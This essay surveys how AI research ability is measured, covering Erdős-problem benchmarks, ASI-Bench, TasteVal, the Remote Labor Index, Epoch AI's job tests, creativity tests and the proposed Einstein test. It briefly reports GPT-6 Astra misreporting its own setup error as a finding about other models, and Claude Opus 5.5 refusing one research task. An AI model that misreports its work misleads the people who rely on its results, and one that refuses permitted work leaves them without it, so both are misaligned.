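That solution disproved a conjecture from 1931, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 has the same property, although its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of *n* whole numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like.

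Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different settings. It solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Erdős's question, roughly | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can numbers be if all their selections have different sums? | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network that is almost two-colourable need infinitely many colours, however close it is? | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
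| 126 | Do sums of pairs from a set always involve many different primes? | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can forbidding one pattern in a network produce any given rational growth rate in the number of links? | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts together cost more than $220,000. Most of the other 63 problems also got between two and five attempts, and none succeeded.

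Requiring proofs in Lean probably makes the scores too low, because $300 may not cover proving the known results that Lean's library lacks. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, its proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because of one such result.

### What 2 out of 68 can tell us

These scores alone don't prove that Astra is better than the other models. The 95% confidence interval for 2 successes in 68 attempts runs from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model that solved none could still have a true success rate of up to 5%. If all five models were equally good, two successes would both go to the same model about 20% of the time.

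The repeated attempts are much better evidence. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, each for less than $300, while the other four models each tried once and failed. If all ten attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the four failures would have fallen on the other four models only once in 210 cases, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is not perfectly fair, however, because the agent's settings varied between attempts.

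Astra would probably solve the same two problems if it retook the test under the same budget. The wide interval describes how well it might do on other problems of this kind. It is only a rough guide, because Bloom picked the problems by hand and some are closely related. Seven concern a kind of number set called a Sidon set. Three are versions of the question of how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the list has a statement for each. Proving one would immediately disprove the other two, so a single discovery could raise a model's score by 4.4 percentage points.

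By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's large release that month. None of the models tested by then had training data recent enough to include these solutions, but future models will.

Testers could drop the solved problems and compare all models on the rest, but this would change what the score means. Astra's original score would fall from 2 of 68 to 0 of 51, because both problems it solved are among the 17 dropped. The remaining problems are also still unsolved after OpenAI's release, so they are probably harder on average. A later model that scored 3% on them could be much stronger than Astra was when it scored about 3% on all 68. Testers need to keep publishing dated results for each problem so that others can account for these differences.

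### From famous results to success rates

The most impressive mathematical results of 2026 came from outside these benchmarks. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says the release became known as the "Mathpocalypse". Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that one manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving a large class of famously difficult problems exactly.

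On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that it has 17 million lines and also proves the stronger generalised Riemann hypothesis. As recently as September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) had described a Claude model's partial progress on the problem as a major improvement.

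These results show that AI can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but not how often it succeeds. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complained that most public evidence about AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled experiments. He had four main concerns.

**Unreported failures.** If a company announces ten solutions, it matters whether its model tried 12 problems or 12,000. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems for the October release, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. But OpenAI chose those problems, and a different selection could have given a very different rate.

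A model that solves a problem for $50 is much more useful than one that needs $5 million, but companies often don't disclose what they spent. On FrontierMath Erdős, a 3% success rate at $300 per attempt comes to about $10,000 per solution.

OpenAI's model produced almost all of its October results from a simple prompt. Alpöge worked with Claude through repeated attempts at the Riemann hypothesis, and his expertise played a major role. The work on the Riemann hypothesis is the greater achievement, but the October results are better evidence of what AI can do alone.

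**Contamination** is possible even with open problems. As far as anyone knows, no complete solution has been published, but a model may have found most of one in an old paper.

A fixed list with a fixed budget deals with the first three. Adamczewski and Bloom add that it lets testers compare models, since each gets the same problems under the same conditions.

The list also helps in judging outside results. Bloom chose the 68 problems before OpenAI's release, so nobody can have picked them to make it look good. A quarter of them were solved within about two months. Few people would have predicted that from the 3% score, which measures one attempt on a small budget, so forecasters should follow both numbers.

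### Grades of significance

A simple count of solved problems gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a question few people care about. FrontierMath: Open Problems therefore sorts its problems into four tiers before anyone has solved them. The last column converts these tiers to a simpler scale.

| Tier | What Epoch AI requires | Rough grade |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | publishable |
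| Solid result | a strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were this good | publishable |
| Major advance | a typical mathematician in the broad area would take note | notable |
| Breakthrough | a typical mathematician in any area would want to know | field-changing |

Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three reviews them. If more than one tier seems plausible, Epoch AI chooses the lower one. HorizonMath also has levels, but they mainly describe how hard its creators expect a problem to be rather than how interesting it is, and a long calculation can be very hard without interesting anyone.

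Judges can change their minds about how notable a problem is once they see a solution. The first problem AI solved on Epoch AI's list was a question about hypergraphs from the mathematician Will Brian. Epoch AI reported in *First AI solution on FrontierMath* that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved it and that three other models could too. Brian expected the result to be publishable in a specialist journal. But in July the change log on the *FrontierMath* page recorded that Epoch AI had removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough.

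That decision may have been right, but if judges lower a problem's grade whenever AI solves it, no AI solution can ever count as a breakthrough. A better practice would be to keep the original grade on record and grade the solution separately. Epoch AI went some way towards this in January, when it listed in advance the circumstances that would make a solution less impressive, such as an overlooked earlier result that contains most of the answer or a supercomputer search that needs little insight.

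The theorem and its proof can also deserve different grades. Mathematicians knew long before November that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would change the field. They don't yet know how much they will learn from this one, because Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Tao argues that a result contributes fully only once other mathematicians have understood it, used it and worked it into the standard theory, and that the last step is the slowest. An early grade for a proof should therefore be provisional.

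Judges also have to decide who deserves the credit. A team found the M23 polynomial in August, and one of its members said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI at first credited the solution to humans. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. It will soon be hard to tell what mathematicians could have done without AI, which will make it hard to maintain a purely human baseline.

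### Why nobody knows the difficulty in advance

The mathematicians who proposed problems for Epoch AI guessed how long the person best suited to each one would have to work for an even chance of solving it. The shortest guess was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. Many warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

A history of failed attempts is usually the best evidence that a problem is difficult, but it can also mislead if only a few people tried or they all tried the same approach. The Erdős–Sós conjecture (problem 548 in the table above) dates from 1962, and mathematicians had proved many special cases. Astra's proof of the whole conjecture is, in Adamczewski and Bloom's words, "surprisingly short and elegant". It lists the network's points in every possible order and counts certain links in two different ways.

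A short proof is easy to check but can be hard to find, because far more short arguments fail than succeed. The length of this proof therefore doesn't show that the problem was easy. Astra found the proof in only one of three attempts.

Repeated attempts give a more objective measure of difficulty, at least for a particular model. Problem 74 was easy for Astra, which solved it on every attempt, once for $47. Problem 571 was harder, with one success in three at a cost of $617. Testers could publish these figures for each new model and see how quickly the cost of solving a given problem falls. They could not have known the figures in advance, and still have none for the problems Astra never solved.

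Results are also subject to a selection effect, because the problems that AI solves first will tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated. If AI solved three problems in the "major advance" tier while 30 remained unsolved, the three successes would be weaker evidence than they seem, since those problems might have belonged in a lower tier. Solving most of the tier would be much stronger evidence.

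Progress is also uneven within mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported on 19 November, the day before Alpöge announced his proof, that the search for elliptic curves of high rank showed "AI's current limits". Elliptic curves are a family of equations, and a curve's rank describes how rich its set of fractional solutions is. Epoch AI's list also includes a problem about such curves.

### Sciences that need experiments

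Open problems work well as test questions when a calculation can check the answer, as it can in a fair amount of science. HorizonMath has problems from statistical mechanics and continuum physics, and Epoch AI's list has one about committee elections. In most of biology, chemistry and medicine, however, checking an answer takes an experiment, which makes grading slower, more expensive and less certain.

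Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 explanations for a disease, of which ten are correct. If an experiment supports a correct explanation 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, it will support about 8 correct explanations and 50 false ones, so only about one in seven supported explanations is correct. Repeating the experiment on these 58 would leave about 6 correct explanations and 2 or 3 false ones. The proof checker Lean doesn't require this repetition, and it can check thousands of proofs without a laboratory.

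Many great scientific questions are also too vague to serve as test items. "What is dark matter?" doesn't specify what would count as an answer. A tester would have to replace it with a narrower question, such as what a particular detector will record. A system could answer that question correctly for the wrong reason, or have the right theory but answer incorrectly because of a mistake about the detector.

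The closest scientific equivalent of First Proof would use experiments that laboratories have finished but not published. AI systems and specialists would both predict the results, and testers would score the predictions against the data. This would be fairly cheap because the laboratories have already paid for the experiments. A system could do better than every specialist, but the test would cover only questions that people had thought to investigate.

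The scientific equivalent of an open mathematical problem would be a target that nobody has reached, such as a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. Such a material is much harder to find than to check, since a laboratory that has a sample can measure its resistance. But someone first has to make the sample, and a failure could mean that the AI's idea was wrong, that the laboratory made the sample badly, or that no such material exists. A fair benchmark would need to give every system the same laboratory budget, much as FrontierMath Erdős gives every model $300, and report every failed sample as well as the successes.

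## Whole research projects and paid work with less and less human guidance

Testers can measure an AI by how much human help it still needs, much as a driving instructor judges a learner. The instructor explains every movement at first, later names only the next turn, and finally gives only a destination. To do this with AI, testers keep the task and the scoring fixed, remove one kind of help at a time, and see how far the score falls.

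### ASI-Bench

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) presents 60 research projects from 11 sciences, from astronomy to robotics. Each project has a goal, data and a list of files the system must produce, and a program scores those files against a reference result. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours on the benchmark, or more than 500 hours per project.

Every system attempts every project under four conditions. The table shows the average score for 18 combinations of model and harness, and those of two strong systems.

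| What the system gets | Average | GPT-5.6 Sol (highest effort) | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, step by step | 50.91 | 71.78 | 72.29 |
| General method only | 29.10 | 49.57 | 45.80 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 | 40.70 |
| Goal and data, with distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 | 42.39 |

In one project, the data are snapshots of a pattern that changes on a flat surface. The system has to predict what the pattern will look like later, measure some of its physical properties, and submit charts and working code.

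With full guidance, the prompt contains the equation that governs the pattern and the formulas for calculating each time step, so the system mainly has to turn them into a program.

In the next condition, the prompt omits the equation but describes its ingredients, such as weak damping and a tendency for long waves to grow. It also recommends a family of methods that break the pattern into waves and can handle fast and slow changes together.

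When given only the goal and data, the system gets the snapshots, the starting pattern and a file of parameters. It has to work out a suitable equation and choose a way to solve it.

The last condition adds facts about other systems that form patterns, such as chemical reactions and thin films of liquid. It also adds unhelpful notes ("try a simpler neural surrogate first?") and chatter about sports and the semiconductor market. These distractions barely changed the average score.

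### Is procedure the bottleneck?

Removing the step-by-step procedure lowers the average score by about 22 points, and removing the method as well lowers it by only 2.5 more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a complete procedure, rather than choosing the method.

Token use fits this explanation. Systems used 6.9 million tokens per project when they had a method but no procedure, compared with 4.4 million with full guidance and about 5.4 million with only the goal and data. They may have spent much of that effort trying to make the suggested method work.

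But in the pattern project, the first cut removes the equation as well as the procedure. Finding the right equation is a separate scientific problem, and a system could fail at it while being very good at turning methods into steps. The instructions for contributing new projects also say that full guidance should include equations, so other projects probably have the same problem. Testers could measure the two skills separately by adding a fifth condition that gives the equation but no procedure.

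The small second drop also does not prove that choosing a method is easy. If a system can't carry out a method it is given, it does no worse when it has to choose the method itself. The projects it can still do without a procedure may be the ones where the right method is obvious.

Removing guidance reveals differences between models that full instructions hide. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are nearly tied when given the full method, but 11 points apart when given only the goal and data. The exact gap is uncertain because Opus 5 had a single run and GPT-5.6 Sol's score in that condition typically varied by almost 4 points between runs.

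Reasoning effort also affects scores. At a lower setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.86 when given only the goal and data, level with Opus 5. Zhou and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model, so the best current systems may score considerably higher.

### Can ASI-Bench show superintelligence?

ASI-Bench has no human baseline for its four conditions, so we can't tell whether a good specialist would score higher or lower than 51.60. We also can't tell why the average is only about 51 with full instructions. The systems may be making mistakes that a competent scientist would avoid, or the scoring rules may be harsh.

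Like any answer key, the scale also cannot measure performance beyond the reference result, because a system gets full marks for matching that result, which a script can reproduce.

A perfect score by an AI given only the goal and data would show superhuman breadth, because no scientist could do expert work in all 11 sciences. But it could not show that the AI had greater depth than the people who prepared the references.

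Independence is also different from ability, since a mediocre scientist can work without supervision. A scale based on guidance reaches its maximum once a system needs no guidance.

The design could detect whether human guidance makes a system's results worse, which would be one sign of superhuman ability. A grandmaster's advice, for example, would now weaken a chess engine. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2 points higher when it chose its own method than when it had the experts' advice, but that difference is within the normal variation between runs. If future systems did clearly better without the advice in most of the sciences, that would be evidence that they choose methods better than the experts do.

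### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight machine-learning research tasks. The tasks were meant to measure "experimental taste", the ability to design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

They keep the tasks secret but published a similar one as an example. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts new text, and every language counts equally. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher has to find out whether that helps, which pages to throw away and what order to put the rest in. Every experiment uses computing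 time, so it helps to choose informative ones.

The researcher, whether human or AI, only describes the experiments. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, without knowing whether it is working for a person or a model. This controls for programming ability, so models gain no advantage from writing better code or writing it faster than people. The split does not seem to hold models back, since Opus 4.8 performed about as well when it did both jobs itself.

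Each researcher has 40 hours of computing time on one chip. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached after 40, its "compute multiplier" is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best expert attempt on each task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably beat the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so the result is based on seven. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including salary.

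The experts in the comparison group had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and they were paid to read up on the subject first, but there were only about three per task. The best of three people picked at random from a group is, on average, at the group's 75th percentile, so beating that person is much easier than beating the best researcher alive.

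The results in *TasteVal* look much better for AI than those in *TASTE*, but Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts' opinions of research proposals, while Jaffe and Sherburn measured what happened when someone ran the experiments.

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, so new models reach a given result much sooner. The quality of their final results, however long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration.

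This scale can continue above human level. Once a model beats the expert's final score, a direct comparison shows only how soon it did so. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and convert the result into human units. For example, if a new model were three times as efficient as Opus 5, and Opus 5 were 1.2 times as efficient as the expert, the new model's multiplier would be 3 × 1.2 = 3.6. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose best possible scores are far above the experts'. Testers can keep adding comparisons while the tasks leave room for improvement, but errors in each comparison carry over to the next.

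TasteVal still gives the researcher a lot of guidance, including a clear goal and a score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the scores on four of the tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the effect. The experts worked on the easier version, so 0.54 probably understates how well Opus 5 would compare with them under equal conditions.

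An AI reviewer searched the literature to see how original the submissions were. It found no new component in any of the 540 AI submissions it checked, or in any of the experts' final submissions, most of which combined known techniques. TasteVal therefore can't show whether people are more inventive than AI. Its tasks may be easier to do well with existing ideas.

### The Remote Labor Index

Testers can also compare an AI's work with work that someone has already bought from a person. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

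The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the index has 240 projects in 23 fields. With 240 projects, those scores mean that successes rose from 6 to about 99 in 13 months. The margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points either way, so chance can't explain the lead over the other two models.

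A score of 100% would mean much more than matching a typical freelancer. Suppose two equally good freelancers do the same projects and judges call 20% of the pairs a tie. Each would win 40% of the comparisons and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. The AI's 41.3% may therefore be closer to human level than it sounds. Testers could check this by having a second group of professionals do the same projects.

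### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

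Graders then checked the work by hand against a list of what Epoch AI expects from its employees. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of ability. No model met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a useful intermediate mark by matching a contractor at analysing a data centre.

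A model can average 82% and still fail every task because it must meet every requirement to pass. If a task had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time (0.82²⁰). Real failures are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

The choice of tasks also contributes to the lack of passes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, "no task passed" will remain true however many jobs AI takes over. Testers should keep those tasks in the total.

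In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' responses that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models rather than a mistake in its own setup. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

### Why the results differ

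These results don't contradict each other. Claude Opus 5.5 beat experts on TasteVal, where it received a score after every experiment and could keep improving its work. Nobody scored the models' drafts during Epoch AI's test, so the models had to judge when their work was good enough. Hong found that they tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that bias can't fix its mistakes just by reviewing its work.

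The same weakness appears in TasteVal. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. This does less damage on a task like TasteVal, where the score is reliable and a researcher can recover from a wrong conclusion when the next score comes in, than in a finished report, where the wrong conclusion stays.

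The tests also have different pass marks. When the standard is a freelancer's finished project, which may have flaws, an AI only has to do as well. Epoch AI's graders instead check the work against an explicit list, and one serious omission is enough to fail it.

Finally, each test covers different work, so a ranking for "real work" depends heavily on which work the testers choose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields where its creators expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance. It leaves out industries such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx despite weak software engineering, but Fable 5.2 is far ahead of it on Epoch AI's tasks.

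### From one worker to whole teams

Once AI does as well as individual professionals, testers will need harder comparisons. They could compare it with one specialist working for a week, then five people for three months, then fifty for a year. This would give forecasters milestones between a single worker and the enormous research organisation in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

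New human baselines would soon become too expensive. At TasteVal's average cost, 24 expert attempts cost about $220,000. At the same salary of $119 an hour, a team of ten working 2,000 hours each would cost about $2.4 million, and 24 such attempts would cost $57 million before computing costs. Time horizons rate tasks by how long people need for them, so they are also limited by the shortage of long human attempts.

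Companies could provide cheaper baselines from projects they have finished but kept private, if they recorded the hours and money spent. An AI system would start with the same files and budget as the original team. Testers would have to include abandoned projects too, because a sample of only successes would make the human teams look better than they were.

The results would also need a measure that extends beyond the team's level. Software is a good candidate because testers can check that a new program does everything the old one did, then measure its speed and running costs. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. A task of that size is right for a comparison with a team, but a single success doesn't show how often such projects fail.

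Even then, people would have chosen the goal. To remove this last piece of guidance, a funder could give an AI system and several human research groups the same budget and a broad field, such as battery chemistry, and let each decide what to work on. Independent laboratories could test the resulting batteries without knowing who had designed them. The funder would need to run many contests, because one lucky discovery could decide any single contest. The results would also take years.

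## Creativity: from new combinations to new theories

A system that chooses its own research topics needs good ideas as well as skill. The philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She also distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new to history. A child who works out alone why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has an idea that is new to the child but more than 2,000 years old.

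If testers already know the answer to a question, a system that finds it has produced an idea that is at most new to itself. The answer to an open problem is new to everyone, but someone still has to judge how surprising and valuable it is.

Boden described three ways to have a creative idea.

| Kind | What it involves | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining | joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | comparing an atom to the solar system | armchairs shaped like avocados, which OpenAI's DALL-E drew in 2021 |
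| Exploring | finding something new within existing rules | a new chess opening | AlphaGo's Move 37 |
| Transforming | changing the rules, so that impossible ideas become possible | geometry without Euclid's rule about parallel lines | none that experts agree on |

In March 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The program estimated that a human would choose the move about once in 10,000 times, and some commentators at first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The move was new, surprising and apparently valuable, but it followed the rules of Go, and inventing a game as good as Go would have been a different kind of achievement.

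Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, similarly sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They list weather prediction as an AI example of a new solution, and a formula for the concentration of dark matter as one of a new law. For new frameworks, such as calculus, their table has a question mark in place of an AI example.

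### Ten unrelated words

Psychologists often measure creativity by how widely people's ideas range. An older test asks for unusual uses for a brick, and raters score the answers. The Divergent Association Task, which needs no raters, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible.

A program converts each noun into a vector, a list of numbers based on which words tend to appear together in a huge collection of text. It then calculates how similar each pair of vectors is, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation:

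score = 100 × (1 − average similarity)

Suppose a list had only three words, "cat", "dog" and "thimble", and so three pairs instead of the 45 in a real list. If the similarities were 0.76 for cat and dog, 0.05 for cat and thimble, and 0.03 for dog and thimble, the average would be 0.28 and the score 72. Replacing "dog" with a word less similar to "cat" would raise the score.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people, and the top tenth were even further ahead.

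If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile of everyone, and the average of the top tenth is at about the 96th. When the researchers increased the randomness of GPT-4's word choices, it scored 85.6, which was higher than 72% of people but below the top half's average.

The human average also varies between samples. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 80.86 among 26,585 people, while *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, an earlier comparison with GPT-4, reports 76.95. A model that scored 79 would therefore beat the human average in the earlier study but not in the 2026 one.

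Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models did better, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. Zhuo's team concludes that size alone may not keep making models more creative. The shrinking gains could be partly due to the test, which has a maximum score. Ten vectors can't all point in opposite directions, so their average similarity can't be lower than −1/9, and no list can score more than about 111.

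A system can also score highly with little variety between its lists. GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and a later version, GPT-4-turbo, included "ocean" in more than 90%. Among people, the most common word was "car", at 1.4%. The test measures only how different the words within one list are, so a system could give the same high-scoring list every time without losing points.

The task can't identify genius because it doesn't measure whether ideas are valuable. A list of ten unrelated nouns isn't useful, and a short program with access to the word vectors could search for a nearly perfect one. At best, the task measures one part of creativity, the ability to produce varied ideas before choosing among them.

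### Expert judges

Experts can judge the quality of a finished story or picture, ideally without knowing who or what made it. In a 2024 contest, GPT-4 and the award-winning novelist Patricio Pron each proposed 30 titles and then wrote a short text for all 60. Literary critics and scholars gave 5,400 ratings, using questions based on Boden's definition of creativity, and Pron won clearly. In another study, cited by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, models' stories passed the Torrance Test of Creative Writing 3 to 10 times less often than professional writers' stories. Both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

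An AI could also do the judging. In a preliminary comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4 rated creative texts more consistently than human experts did, but consistent ratings can still be wrong.

Expert panels can show that a system writes as well as professionals, but they are less reliable at judging work that breaks with tradition. In 1863 the jury of the Paris Salon rejected Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, now one of the most famous paintings of its century. A similar panel would mark an AI down for the same kind of originality, and might give full marks to a perfect imitation of Mozart, whose style stopped being new more than 200 years ago.

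Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wants AI to reach the level of a new Einstein, Picasso or Mozart, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. Judgments of Picasso and Mozart depended partly on how later artists used their ideas, which no panel could have known when the work was new. Einstein's theories are easier to assess because they make predictions that observers can check.

### The Einstein test

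Hassabis has proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would count success as AGI. But this is a test for genius-level ability in physics, a much higher bar than AGI as defined here, since the median person could not discover general relativity.

In general relativity, gravity is the curving of space and time by matter, not a force that pulls objects. Objects follow the straightest available paths through this curved space and time. The theory explained why Mercury's orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's laws predict.

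To run the test, researchers would have to:

1. Train a model from scratch on text from before the cut-off date.
2. Teach it to answer questions without giving it modern knowledge.
3. Describe a problem that physicists of the time recognised.
4. Supply experimental results on request, but only ones that laboratories of the time could have produced.
5. Compare the theory it proposes with Einstein's equations and with later observations.

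Later observations matter because a system might find a different theory that is just as good. The system should also have to commit to one theory, because if it produced 10,000 and the testers picked out the right one, the testers would have done much of the work.

The 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it might seem. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1911 he predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. Mathematicians had also worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model trained on this work would have to finish a theory that Einstein had already begun, whereas a model with a 1904 cut-off would have to begin the theory itself.

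Testers could give intermediate scores by revealing Einstein's steps one at a time and recording how many a system needs before it finds the theory. The first hint might be that a falling person does not feel their own weight, and a later one that the geometry of curved spaces could describe gravity. A system that needed three hints would score higher than one that needed five, even if neither could find the theory without hints.

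Easier discoveries would provide further reference points. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests testing a model with a 1930 training cut-off on later inventions and ideas, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

### Models that know only old text

Several teams built such models in 2025 and 2026. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, asked five of them about 1,744 historical events. The table shows how often each model gave correct information beyond what was in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

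| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Events before the cut-off | Events after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

These models are far too weak to rediscover general relativity. On the harder part of a multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing would give about 25%, the basic version of TypewriterLM scored 27.9%. Talkie-1930 scored 35.6%, and a small modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 51.6%.

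**Scarce text** is one reason. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens for TypewriterLM, and Levine and colleagues collected 260 billion for Talkie-1930. In April, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could gather well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is much weaker than current systems.

The text is also poor, because computers read it from scans of old pages. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on conventional scans was only 30% as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

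Both collections are mainly in English, but Einstein published in German and relied on mathematics by German, French and Italian authors, so a fair test would need those sources too. Researchers could make up for some of the missing text by training the model on mathematical problems that a program can check, because this practice can improve reasoning without adding facts about physics. But they would have to exclude any mathematics from after the cut-off.

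**Leaked knowledge** is harder to deal with. Talkie-1930 contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records that give every volume of a journal the date of its first issue, so a journal founded in 1890 could bring in volumes from the 1960s. This is especially worrying for the Einstein test because physicists published their work on relativity in long-running journals.

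The percentages in the last column probably understate the leakage, because the models also fail to recall most of the legitimate events. If TypewriterLM recalls leaked events as often as legitimate ones, about 3% of later events (0.6/20.3) must have leaked into its training data, and one clear paragraph about curved space could be enough to spoil the test.

Modern knowledge can also enter a model when researchers teach it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and chat with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter and limited every answer in their training examples to words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

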